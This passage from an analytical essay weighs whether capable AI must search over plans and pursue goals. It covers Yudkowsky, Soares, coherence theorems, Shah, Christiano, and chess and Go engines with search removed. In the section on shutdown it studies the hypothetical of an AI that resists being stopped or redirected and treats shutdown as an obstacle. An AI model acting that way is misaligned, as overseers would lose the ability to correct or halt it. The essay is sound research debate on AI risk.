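A complete table of the products of two ten-digit numbers would have 10²⁰ entries, since there are 20 digits with ten possible values each. Changing almost any digit changes the answer. People find these products by long multiplication, which needs only the products of single digits and a rule for carrying. They don't memorize the table, or imagine possible answers and score them.

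A trained network can also learn a compact procedure that turns a description of a problem into a response, even for problems that never came up in training. Such a procedure is a third option besides the table and the search. Premise 2 excludes only the table. Defenders of premise 3 must also show that no compact procedure would be good enough, which doesn't follow from the huge number of combinations.

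New kinds of obstacle make a better case for search than new examples of a familiar kind. Long multiplication works on numbers that nobody has multiplied before, but it doesn't directly give the square root of 1,369. Someone who knows only how to multiply can still find it by search. They try 30, which gives 900, and 40, which gives 1,600, and after a few more guesses they reach 37. For each guess, they predict the result and compare it with the one they want. They can solve a new kind of problem with an old skill because they can recognize the right answer before they know a method for finding it.

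Barnett and Gillen expect a capable system to do this on a much larger scale. It is less clear how often hard research requires it, partly because they have not defined "new" precisely, as they admit. They describe a rough spectrum from copying the training data, through finding Go strategies that nobody has seen before, to inventing special relativity from scratch. If a network overcomes some obstacle without searching, a defender of premise 3 can always reply that the obstacle wasn't new enough. A fair test would require both sides to agree beforehand on which obstacles count as new.

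An AI that has overcome a hundred obstacles on the way to a goal can probably overcome another of roughly the same sort. But its record doesn't show whether it searches over plans, because a good learned procedure would produce the same record. Only obstacles of a different sort would help distinguish search from a learned procedure.

Barnett and Gillen observed in January 2024 that GPT-4 was mostly useful for tasks similar to its training data and that it failed relatively often to keep pursuing a goal when it met new obstacles. This fits their view that a system relying on stored responses will eventually face a problem they don't cover. It does not show that search is the only remedy, since a network trained on more varied problems might learn procedures that work on a wider range of new ones.

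Yudkowsky would answer that the third option leads back to search, because he expected training to find deep patterns, including goal-seeking. If so, a network that generalizes far enough will have learned to search. Whether this happens depends on which procedures training finds most easily, and we can't determine that by counting obstacles.

### A plan like a laser

Soares defended premise 3 differently, by considering what makes a plan work. In his notes on the conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky, he used Yudkowsky's comparison of good thinking to a laser, in which the photons all move in step. Soares wrote that a large language model of that time, if asked for a detailed plan to save the world, would suggest impossible actions, ignore the circumstances and include steps that undid one another. A working plan has steps that support each other and ways to get back on course when something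 goes wrong.

Soares gives the example of a plan for founding a company that almost always makes its owner rich. To be that reliable, the plan has to include ways to spot competitors and deal with whatever they do. Soares found such a plan frightening regardless of who or what wrote it. The plan itself contains the ability to keep steering towards wealth, and a plan with the same ability could steer towards something else.

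He illustrated the opposite, a plan that wastes resources, with two trades. Someone gives five oranges for two apples, then gives the two apples for four oranges, and ends up with one orange fewer. The first trade makes sense only if two apples are worth at least five oranges, and the second only if they are worth at most four, so nobody with fixed values for fruit would make both. A plan that never wastes resources in this way therefore looks as if a consistent set of preferences produced it.

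Yudkowsky didn't think any central part of the mind had to enforce this consistency. He compared it to a long calculation, which can end in a true statement about numbers even though nothing in the brain has checked every number. It is enough that each small step follows the rules of arithmetic. In his view, training can likewise make the parts of a system consistent with one another until the whole system pursues its goals effectively.

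But a system can be consistent without searching at run time. A fixed price list is a stored response, and a shopkeeper who follows one will never make that losing pair of trades, even if the prices were copied from the shop next door and the shopkeeper never calculates the consequences of a sale. Soares himself said the consequentialism was in the plan, not in the thinking behind it. The laser comparison is therefore some evidence about how successful plans behave, but much weaker evidence about how a system produces them.

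Soares also conceded that someone with enough skill could design a mind whose plans always fail in one chosen respect, although he expected ordinary training to work against this. He added that knowing a plan is consistent is not enough to identify its goal.

### What coherence theorems prove

Yudkowsky believed that *coherence theorems* supported this picture. These mathematical results connect consistent choices with maximizing *expected utility*. *Utility* is a number that represents how much an agent prefers an outcome, and expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability.

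The best-known result is due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns choices between lotteries, such as a 30% chance of an apple and a 70% chance of an orange. Suppose an agent can rank every pair of lotteries, never ranks them in a circle, and satisfies two further conditions on how its preferences respond to changing probabilities. Then there is a utility function $u$ such that the agent finds lottery $L$ at least as good as lottery $M$ exactly when

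$$\sum_i p_i\, u(x_i) \ge \sum_i q_i\, u(x_i)$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that $L$ and $M$ give to outcome $x_i$.

*There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 essay, describes how people use such results to draw a conclusion about AI. They claim the theorems show that an agent that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue *dominated* strategies, meaning strategies for which some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. They add that sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies, and conclude that it will be representable as maximizing expected utility. The essay rejects the first claim, about what the theorems show.

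Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, assumes an agent that already meets the conditions. It does not show that an agent which breaks one of them must lose anything. A traveller might be unable to rank a seaside holiday against a mountain holiday, even if one of them becomes £10 cheaper. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to give the two holidays equal scores, and then a £10 discount on one would make its score higher.

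The traveller could lose money by swapping the seaside holiday for the mountain one and then swapping back at a price £10 higher. They still have no utility function, but they can avoid this loss by never accepting anything worse than an option they have already given up.

Shah made a different criticism in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. He accepted that a highly capable agent would look to people like a maximizer of expected utility, but he denied that this reveals much about it, because some utility function fits any behaviour at all. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ the agent's next action. Define

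$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent would do } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent earns one point at every step by always doing what it was going to do anyway, and no other behaviour can earn more. A robot that constantly twitches perfectly maximizes a function like this, and so does an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with A. Neither has a goal in the ordinary sense, and there is no obvious way to exploit either.

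The construction works because Shah lets utility depend on the whole history, including the agent's actions. If utility could depend only on the state of the world at a particular time, the theorem would exclude more, but it doesn't require AI systems to have such preferences. Barnett and Gillen's formula does restrict goals in this way. Where the robot ended up doesn't show whether it twitched at every step, so constant twitching doesn't count as an outcome goal. Their definition therefore avoids Shah's objection, but they still need a separate reason to believe a capable AI would have outcome goals.

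Shah agreed that nobody would deliberately build an intelligent AI that only twitches. He argued that this is a fact about how people build things, so an argument that relies on it is empirical. He also expected that an agent that explicitly represents and maximizes a utility function would usually pursue goals, because the function would have to be fairly simple.

Several replies tried to recover part of the original argument. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) called Shah's argument technically sound but held that it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argued that coherence arguments may not prove that an AI will pursue goals but can still give a reason to expect a push in that direction. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the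 behavior of advanced AI?* accepted Shah's point that coherence is compatible with any history of behaviour.

Grace's claim is easier to defend for a trained network, because training can supply the push. If developers grade a network by how much fruit it has at the end, trading in circles lowers its score, and training will tend to remove the habit. But the push is there because the developers chose to grade results, and it acts only on mistakes that lower the score during training. A network that trades fruit perfectly may still make inconsistent choices about something that never affected its score. It may also have learned good prices for fruit, like the shopkeeper, without learning to search.

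An AI that maximizes expected utility doesn't have to care only about results. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*, an essay from May 2026, points out that a utility function can cover the agent's actions as well as the states they lead to. For instance, a trading program could value profit but place far more value on not sending false reports. The essay argues that, in theory, agents with preferences about their own actions can be arbitrarily competitive. Real competition might still favour programs without such preferences, but that would be a claim about markets and training, which decision theory can't prove.

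Barnett and Gillen's argument doesn't rely on the theorems. They write that people could usually treat an AI as an approximate utility maximizer if it avoided losses and took every available gain across many problems, but that they haven't assumed enough about the AI's abilities to draw that conclusion. They assume only that it can reliably produce particular outcomes despite varied obstacles. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, also puts less weight on formal models of how an AI makes decisions, and suggests that it is sometimes more important to ask what sort of goals, if any, the AI is likely to develop.

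## Is the claim about behaviour or about the algorithm inside?

According to premise 3, a system capable of hard tasks must choose its actions by their predicted outcomes. People who argue about this premise often mean different things by it. On the *behavioural reading*, a system counts as consequentialist if it keeps reaching an outcome despite new obstacles, whatever happens inside it. On the *mechanistic reading*, it must search over plans.

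Barnett and Gillen's formula for an outcome goal is behavioural, because it doesn't specify how the system chose its actions. Premise 4 is about what a strong search will find, so it needs premise 3 to hold in the mechanistic sense, or something close to it. An argument that establishes premise 3 only in the behavioural sense therefore needs a further step before premise 4.

### A blender that fetches its own apples

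Soares (2023) stated the behavioural reading most plainly, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. Some people had said that large language models turned out not to want much, and asked when the researchers who had expected goal-seeking AI would change their minds. Soares replied that the AI of the time was also bad at long projects, such as new large-scale engineering or a long series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing. He thought that AI's not wanting much and its being bad at long projects were more or less the same fact.

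According to Soares, an AI *wants* an outcome in the behaviourist sense if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. People don't usually say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, they might start talking about its goals without knowing anything about its wiring. A chess program that wins however its opponent plays also meets the definition, at least on the chessboard.

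Soares argued that long projects keep going wrong in ways nobody expects, so a system that switched to a new target after each setback would never finish one. He said it would be a contradiction, or at least "an extreme surprise", if AI began to succeed at such projects without showing more wanting. He admitted that the point seemed almost tautological.

If the claim is about behaviour, it is nearly true by definition. Suppose an AI can reliably build a working bridge in any valley, whatever goes wrong with the ground, the weather or the suppliers. That AI wants a bridge in the sense used here, which is that it brings one about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. The exceptions are one-off successes. A program that finds a single proof after a million failed attempts has solved a hard problem, but it hasn't reliably steered towards anything.

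A near-tautology can still be worth pointing out. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who reviewed Soares's post in December 2024, observed that AI's failure to persist with long projects by itself disappoints investors and relieves people worried about safety. A company that fixes this problem for investors therefore also removes the reason for relief. Byrnes nevertheless voted against counting the post among the best of its year, because he found it obvious and thought it ignored the real reasons for hope.

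### From building bridges to resisting shutdown

Soares also claimed, with what he said was even less argument, that an AI that performs well in training doesn't have to want the particular thing its developers trained it to achieve. This is compatible with his definition, under which an AI that reliably brings about bridges wants bridges, as long as the range of situations is specified. In Hubinger and colleagues' mazes, where every door was red, the agent wanted both doors and red objects in the behaviourist sense, and only a new kind of maze could show which it would pursue.

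He warned about new situations like this one, where he expected an AI that was very good at removing obstacles to treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. The definition doesn't establish that the AI would do this. An AI might have dealt with thousands of problems involving rock and steel without ever getting around a person who told it to stop. Whether it would also persist against that person depends on what produces its persistence, which the behavioural reading doesn't specify.

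Byrnes described two ways an AI could pursue long projects and still be safe. It might also want to act with integrity, and that desire might take priority over its desire to finish a project whenever the two conflict. Or its developers might shape the desire to finish so that betraying them never looks attractive, even in unfamiliar conditions. He considered this approach sound in principle but doubted whether a method he had examined would be practical. Both possibilities are consistent with everything Soares said about long projects and wanting, so concluding that such an AI is dangerous requires a further premise.

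Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, thought Soares had overstated even the link between long projects and wanting. In a comment on the post, he wrote that a system good at answering "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?" need not want X. He suggested also asking it about Y. If it answers equally well, it may just be good at working out which actions lead to which results.

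A chess program can advise White on one move and Black on the next. Whoever follows its advice will beat nearly any human opponent, but the advice as a whole doesn't favour either colour. A user can redirect the program by asking a different question.

Christiano accepted that a language model connected to suitable tools would find ways around obstacles, so such models already wanted things in 2023 by Soares's definition. But people could change what the models wanted by changing the prompt, and arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test an AI's wants. He objected to using a definition to show that an AI has wants and then assuming that anything with wants will undermine safety measures.

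A defender of Soares answered that a want is still a want if people can see and control it. On this view, the debate should first settle whether long projects require wants and then ask how controllable those wants will be. That order is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Christiano's objection, because nearly all of the danger depends on the second question. The defender added that the wants might become harder to see and control under heavy *reinforcement learning*, which trains a system by rewarding it for its results. Developers now rely on this training a great deal.

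Another commenter imagined an AI working on a six-month project while a person reviews each hour's work and rates how much it seems to help. Such an AI might learn to want a good rating for the next hour and not care how the project turns out. It might also do worse than an AI trained on final results, though the commenter wasn't sure and noted that waiting six months for each piece of feedback is very expensive.

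Christiano also expected AI systems to have wants that people should worry about, but he disagreed with Soares about where those wants would come from. He thought a system that earns high reward in many different contexts is particularly likely to want reward, or something that reliably goes with it. He expected that tendency to grow with general competence, and saw no special connection to long projects.

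### Planning and design

One commenter agreed with Soares about *planning tasks*, in which the system has to keep recovering from surprises, but had doubts about *design tasks*, such as designing a rocket. The commenter thought a large enough network might produce the whole design in a single pass, as a language model can when answering a question. Human engineers would then build a prototype, discover what they had forgotten to specify and ask again. A design that fooled the engineers might sometimes get through, but nothing would strongly favour such designs.

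The same commenter expected Yudkowsky to reply that design works like planning. An engineer tries an idea, sees it fail and changes course, even if this happens only on paper. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can do the same. The distinction therefore rules out persistence only if the network can produce the design in one pass, which the commenter thought had become more believable as language models improved.

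In the rocket example, the engineers and the AI together keep returning to the target after each setback. Whether a system wants anything in the behaviourist sense can therefore depend on where an observer draws its boundary. An accountant with a calculator may steer towards a profit, though the calculator alone doesn't. If a company connected a model to a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step, the combination could be dangerous even if the model alone had no lasting aims. The mechanistic reading also has a boundary problem, since the search might be in the model, in the surrounding program or split between them.

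### Is consequentialism more like calculus or a metaphor?

When Ngo asked for advance predictions in 2021, Yudkowsky answered that Ngo was applying the wrong standard (the answer appears in the log of Yudkowsky's discussion with Shah). He argued that Newton's theory of gravity describes the physical world and led to a bold prediction, the existence of Neptune, whereas probability theory is a set of valid ways to reason, and nobody doubts it for lack of a similar prediction.

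Yudkowsky also compared consequentialism to calculus. He argued that it makes sense to ask Newton how he knows that the planets move as his particular equations describe, but it would be confused to ask him to prove that calculus is powerful by showing a valuable object it had produced. The equivalent question for consequentialism is how we know that real systems come close to the abstraction.

Ngo thought he first had to know whether consequentialism made sense as an abstraction. He reacted to Yudkowsky's claims that something followed from consequentialism much as he would if George Soros told him that something followed from *reflexivity*, Soros's theory that investors' beliefs change the markets they are about. Such an idea might describe something real but be too poorly defined to support robust predictions. Ngo wanted advance predictions, much as people ask each other to bet, to tell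 whether the concept was precise or just an evocative metaphor. He thought calculus didn't need this test because its use in mechanics is clearly defined. He placed the theory of evolution somewhere in between, and warned that people easily get confused when they apply it to culture.

Another participant in the public discussion used expected utility theory to make a prediction about bacteria. Bacteria can often convert one chemical resource into another and back again, so a bacterium should shut down one of the two pathways when running both would waste energy. The prediction is falsifiable, but it concerns only waste, which a bacterium could avoid through simple chemical feedback without comparing outcomes. Confirming it would therefore support the behavioural reading but not the mechanistic one.

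Yudkowsky's comparison with calculus fits the behavioural reading, which is close to a definition and needs no experimental support. The mechanistic reading is a claim about what will be inside trained systems, so Ngo was entitled to ask for evidence. Even on Yudkowsky's account, someone has to show that real systems come close to the abstraction.

The same dispute started again in the comments on Soares's 2023 post. Christiano asked for an example of a task that AI could not do without wanting things. He suspected that the answer would be something like going to the Moon, and that Soares would still be writing such posts after AI had made research and development ten times faster. A commenter pointed to a test Soares had proposed earlier. Developers would train a model only on data up to 1990, ask it what superintelligent machines should do, and see whether it came up with the indirect answers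 that researchers proposed later, such as having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more. Soares didn't expect the next generation of models to pass. But the test measures original thinking, so passing it wouldn't show whether a model had goals or what they were.

Another commenter asked Soares for predictions that could turn out false and offered some of their own. The commenter gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI would write novels that blinded judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop and, if that happened, an 85% chance that a model about as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it. Judges could settle the prediction about novels, but the commenter didn't know how to define "tool-like" to Soares's satisfaction. Someone replied that this was almost the whole disagreement and that measuring it would take new science. The commenter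 then suggested polling AI researchers on how much a system seemed to want things. A poll could settle a bet, but it would mostly measure how the researchers interpreted the behaviour they had seen.

### "Trained to want"

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the link in "Learning to Want", the third chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the book's online supplement, they still define wanting by behaviour. An AI wants something if it behaves as though it does, by steering reliably towards certain outcomes and adapting when conditions change. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes their example of Stockfish, a chess program that they describe as wanting to win because it defends its pieces, lays traps and ends up winning. He also quotes their conclusion that if a mind "is being trained to succeed,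 it is being trained to want." Their definition of wanting nearly guarantees that conclusion.

Elsewhere in the supplement, *The Road to Wanting* moves from behaviour to mechanism. A thermostat shows a very simple kind of wanting because it keeps a house between two temperatures in all sorts of weather. But it can't predict or plan, and if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater forever.

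A digger wasp drags a cricket to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she checks inside. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the check. When the wasp came out, she dragged it back to the entrance and went in to check again. Fabre reported that she did this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp dragged the cricket straight in after two or three rounds.

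The second wasp behaved as though she had learned that her routine was failing. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody can tell from her behaviour what happened in her brain. She may have been following a slightly more flexible rule for skipping steps when something goes wrong. Her behaviour therefore fits both a learned heuristic and a small search.

They still conclude that systems gain a great deal by moving from reflexes towards modelling the world, searching for plans and evaluating outcomes together. They expect this shift to be gradual. As evidence, they argue that small amounts of planning must have been useful to animals long before humans existed, because otherwise mice would have saved energy by keeping brains the size of a spider's. This supports the mechanistic reading, but less strongly than it may appear to, because a bigger brain could also be worth the energy if it stored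 more and better heuristics.

They are less certain about particular tasks. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, they allow that an AI might "possibly" cure Alzheimer's disease without much persistence or strategy, if simple drugs turn out to be enough. They think cancer is more likely to need a driven AI and are fairly confident that ageing would. That ranking depends on facts about biology, so nobody could derive it from a definition of wanting.

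The computer scientist Lance Fortnow objected to the whole approach in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He argued that a computer follows simple instructions, and that our inability to understand a complex program isn't evidence that it has desires. Even if an AI seems to pursue goals, he attributes this to its training, not to independent agency. He concluded that the book "substitutes metaphor for mechanism".

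Simple instructions can carry out a plan search, as they do in a chess program, so Fortnow's description of computers doesn't rule out the mechanistic reading. The behavioural reading doesn't depend on whether the goal-seeking came from training. But Fortnow is right that the book needs a mechanism to predict what an AI will do in unfamiliar conditions. The mechanism it proposes relies heavily on a comparison with animals. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, disputes that comparison in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025). He argues that every ability in an animal exists because it served survival and reproduction, whereas AI training selects whatever settings do well on the developers' tasks. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will inherit an animal's drive to preserve itself, but a weaker reason to doubt that training will produce search, since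 search might also help with the developers' tasks.

### What would count against each reading

Observations could refute the claim that success at long projects goes with a general tendency to persist and adapt, though they could not refute the behavioural reading as a definition. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports an early test of this claim. The researchers gave AI agents short, simple tests of qualities such as persistence and adaptability, then compared the results with scores on SWE-Bench, a set of real software problems. One adaptability test had a correlation of 0.95 with those scores, where 1 is the maximum. General ability might explain much of this, since better models tend to do better at most things. An AI that finished long and surprising projects but did badly on such tests would be evidence against the claim.

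To conclude that an AI that wants things in Soares's sense is dangerous, we would also need to observe what it does when somebody tries to stop or redirect it. If AI systems kept overcoming obstacles for months but dropped the project whenever their users told them to, even when they had a good chance of getting away with carrying on, they would want things in this sense without the stubbornness Soares fears.

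To test the mechanistic reading, researchers have to interfere with the system or look inside it. They could limit how many alternatives an AI can consider and see whether it still overcomes obstacles that both sides agreed in advance to call new. If it did almost as well, search would not be necessary for those obstacles. They could also look in the network for predictions of where different plans lead and alter one of those predictions. If the AI then switched to another plan, that would be good evidence that it chooses by comparing outcomes.

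## Can learned heuristics replace search? Evidence from chess and Go

Chess and Go programs allow a cleaner test of what search contributes than most other AI systems allow, because the search usually runs as a separate routine on top of a trained network. Researchers can switch the search off, let the network play its first choice, and measure how much weaker the program becomes.

### How the network and the search work together

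DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, has a simple version of the design. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network $f$ that takes a board position $s$ and produces two outputs:

$$(p, v) = f(s)$$

The first output, $p$, gives each possible move a probability. A network that proposes moves this way is called a *policy network*, and it works like an expert's first glance at the board. The second output, $v$, is a *value estimate*, which scores the whole position by how likely the player to move is to win.

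*Tree search* uses both outputs to explore what might happen next. For each move it considers, the program records the policy's probability $P$, the number of times $N$ that the search has tried the move, and the average value $Q$ of the positions that the move has led to. It then repeats three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the move with the highest $Q + U$, where $U$ is proportional to $P/(1+N)$. Do the same at each new position until reaching one that the search has not examined.
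2. Run the network on that position to get its move probabilities and its value.
3. Go back along the path, adding one to each $N$ and updating each $Q$.

After 1,600 rounds, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program favours the move it has tried most often.

Suppose the policy gives move A a probability of 60% and move B only 5%. The search tries A repeatedly at first. If the opponent has a strong reply to A, the positions that follow get low values and A's average falls. Its $U$ also shrinks as $N$ grows, so the search tries B more often. If B leads to good positions, the program plays B, even though the policy gave A a much higher probability.

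This is plan search in the full sense, but it uses learned heuristics in two ways. The policy determines which moves the program focuses on, and the value estimate lets it evaluate positions without playing every line to the end of the game.

The search also provides training data for the network. AlphaGo Zero plays against itself, choosing each move by search, and the training algorithm then adjusts the network so that $p$ comes closer to the search's choices and $v$ to the actual winner. The next search starts from better initial estimates. The network thus learns to produce in one pass something close to what previously took 1,600 rounds of search, a form of amortization.

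### AlphaGo Zero with the search switched off

Game programmers measure strength in *Elo* points. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of their games. After 40 days of training and 29 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 when given five seconds to search before each move. Silver and colleagues also tested the network without search, having it always play its most probable move, and it had a rating of 3,055.

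That was a strong result for a system that never looked ahead explicitly. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, which did search, was rated 3,144. But the network alone was rated 2,130 points below the full program. By the usual Elo formula, it would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, although the formula is only a rough guide over so large a gap.

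A good network can still beat a search that has poorer guidance. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) reports how the original AlphaGo's policy network performed against Pachi, an open-source Go program that uses tree search. Without searching, the network won 11% of the time after training only on human games, and 85% after reinforcement learning on games against itself.

### Chess "without search"

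Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind (2024) later tested how far this could go in chess, in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (first circulated as "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search"). They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had the chess program Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds judging each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion judgements and would have taken one machine about 24 years. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict the judgements. The largest had 270 million parameters.

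The network reached a rating of 2895 against people in blitz, a fast form of chess, and solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so memorization can't explain the puzzle score. The network had learned something closer to a general procedure that it could apply to new positions.

The word "grandmaster" needs qualification, because the same model's Lichess rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people tend to resign lost games while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may punish small tactical mistakes more severely. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word when describing such networks. They point out that ratings from fast online games run well above those from face-to-face chess, and that nobody has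 tested these networks at slow time controls.

"Without search" also describes only how the model plays. Every training label came from a Stockfish search, so the model learned from the results of search. Ruoss and colleagues note that their method needs a strong source of answers and is unlikely to do much better than that source. This matters for premise 2 because no equivalent of Stockfish exists for a scientific problem that is still unsolved. AlphaGo Zero learned without an outside teacher, but only because it ran its own search throughout training.

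Even during play, the chess model predicts the chance of winning after each legal move and picks the move with the highest chance, which amounts to a plan search one move deep. Ruoss and colleagues also trained small models to name Stockfish's preferred move directly, without comparing moves. With the same amount of training data, the version that compared moves was about 250 points stronger. Some of that advantage may have come from the data, since the other version learned only from good moves.

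The amount of search can therefore vary by degrees. Ruoss and colleagues ran AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design, at three settings:

| Program | Network picks a move | Network scores the result of each legal move | Tree search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Scoring single moves closes between a fifth and a third of the gap between the network's first choice and the full search. Comparing moves may not explain all of that gain, because this method also relies on the value estimate instead of the policy.

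The DeepMind model received only the current position, so it couldn't detect when it was about to repeat a position for the third time, which makes the game a draw. When it was far ahead and several moves all had a predicted winning chance of almost 100%, it might also start one winning plan, switch to another on the next move, and end up with a draw or even a loss. Soares described the same fault in weak plans, whose steps undo one another. Ruoss and colleagues fixed it by letting Stockfish choose the move in such positions, so their "searchless" player did use some search to finish won games.

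Networks have improved since then. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a 191-million-parameter network on games that Leela had played with search. Playing its top-ranked move without search, the network was rated 2374, compared with 2299 for the DeepMind model on the same scale, and used less than a fiftieth of the computation per move. But to win tournaments, Leela's developers combined this type of network with tree search, and Leela then beat Stockfish in several major computer chess events.

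### How much training replaces how much search?

If training can replace some search, we should be able to measure how much search a given amount of training replaces. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, did this for Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect their own two sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards of different sizes. On the largest board, nine cells by nine, he then varied the number of positions searched during play from 1 to 512.

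He found that ten times as much computation in training could replace about fifteen times as much in search, with no change in playing strength. Since $\log_{10} 15 \approx 1.18$, the relation for a fixed strength is roughly

$$C_{\text{search}} \propto C_{\text{train}}^{-1.18}$$

where $C_{\text{search}}$ is the computation spent on search during play and $C_{\text{train}}$ the computation spent on training. The exchange stops once the search has shrunk to a single position.

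The result surprised Jones, who had expected that gaining strength would take much less computation during play than during training. His explanation is that a search has to improve the choice in only one position, whereas training has to improve choices across every position that might arise.

Whether it is worth training a program longer to reduce search depends on how often it will play. Suppose training takes a million units of computation and search takes 150 units per move. Training ten times as long takes another nine million units and cuts the search to 10 units per move, so the extra training saves computation overall after about 64,000 moves. A popular chess program would soon play that many. But if a research project meets a particular obstacle only once, the extra training would take more computation than it saves, which supports Barnett and Gillen's argument about the effort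 of preparing for rare obstacles.

The rate may not carry over to other tasks. Jones measured it in one game with simple rules, using networks trained on that same game. His training runs also used a tree search of 64 positions for every move, so much of the computation he counted as training was search.

### Search inside a language model

In AlphaGo Zero, a separate program applies the rules of Go and manages the search. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) gave the network more of both jobs in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*. Their 2.7-billion-parameter model, also from DeepMind, uses a language model's architecture but was trained only on game records. It predicts the position after a move, lists the legal moves and estimates their values.

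In external search, an ordinary tree search runs on top of the model and uses it to simulate the game. The model alone had an estimated chess rating of 2923. With 100 simulations per move it rose to 2988, and with 2,000 to 3209. Between 250 and 2,000 simulations, each doubling added about 40 points on average. The ratings are estimates because the full system was too slow to play at the blitz speeds used for the rating scale. Search also made the model stronger at Hex and especially at Connect Four, where 100 simulations added 244 points.

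Schultz and colleagues trained the model for internal search on search trees written out as text, with scores from Stockfish. The model learned to write such trees and then choose a move, without an outside program managing the search. In one position, it first scored the wrong move highest, but found the only winning move after writing out the three most promising lines one step further. It generally played better when it could write a larger tree.

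So training can teach a network to carry out new searches as well as store the results of old ones. A single trained network's success at a task therefore doesn't show that the task can be done without search at run time, particularly if the network writes at length before answering.

### Unusual positions

Most of these tests used positions much like those in training. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, removed certain kinds of position from the training data, such as boards with three white queens. They trained a 270-million-parameter network on the remaining data to predict Stockfish's best move, then tested it on the kinds of position they had removed.

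The network had learned the rules well. It made legal moves at least 96% of the time on most kinds of unfamiliar board, and 90% of the time on extreme ones with up to 15 white knights. Unfamiliar boards hurt its choice of moves more. It chose Stockfish's top move 56% of the time on ordinary positions, 30% on boards with extra pieces, and 2% on the extreme boards. The 2% figure probably overstates the failure, because a player with 15 knights may have many winning moves, and the test counted only Stockfish's top move as correct.

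Full games avoid that problem. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It finished 115 points ahead of the middle version in standard chess, but 124 points behind it in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. Against opponents on Lichess, most of whom don't search like Stockfish, the network did about equally well in both games. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that people also rely on familiar patterns and memorized openings, so the shuffle hurts them too.

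The network came last in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. Nothing in its training had prepared it for that aim. Developers can in principle give a search a new aim just by changing its criterion for judging outcomes, but standard Stockfish can't play Horde either, because it was written to pursue checkmate. The researchers had to use a version that supports other variants.

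More varied training narrows the gap. Schultz and colleagues included games of Chess960, which starts with shuffled pieces, in their training data. Without search, their model was about as strong as the earlier DeepMind model at standard chess, but 70 points stronger at Chess960. Adding 2,000 search simulations then helped it about as much in Chess960 (324 points) as in standard chess (340 points).

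Both sides can use this result. Defenders of learned heuristics can say that a network just needs more varied training. Yudkowsky would call the failures typical of shallow patterns, and Barnett and Gillen could add that someone had to anticipate Chess960 and supply the training games.

Learned heuristics are less reliable when a position requires long calculation, even in ordinary chess. Miłosz and colleagues tested one of Leela's strongest networks, without search, on positions with a forced checkmate. It solved 99.9% of the mates in one and 58.0% of the mates in five. Further training on puzzles alone raised its score on the hardest puzzles from 60% to 68% but made it about 260 rating points weaker in full games. Improving heuristics for one kind of problem can therefore make them worse for others.

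Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found a more specific reason for some mistakes. They studied a Leela network that appears to represent future moves internally, so a network without explicit search may still search. They read off the move each layer would have chosen and found 8,648 puzzle positions in which a middle layer favoured the right move but the final layers replaced it. In 87% of them, the solution involved sacrificing material, and the network usually preferred a quieter move. When they reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of these puzzles.

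A preference for safety is sensible in most games, and these positions had probably never come up in training. In 97% of them, the network's own value estimate was higher after the right move than after the move it chose, so comparing the two, only one move ahead, would have been enough to reject the mistake. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela uses in training, it ranked the right move first in 99.4% of the positions. This is good evidence for a modest version of premise 3, in which heuristics work in the usual cases and comparing outcomes corrects their mistakes in the exceptions.

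### Why chess is a weak model of science

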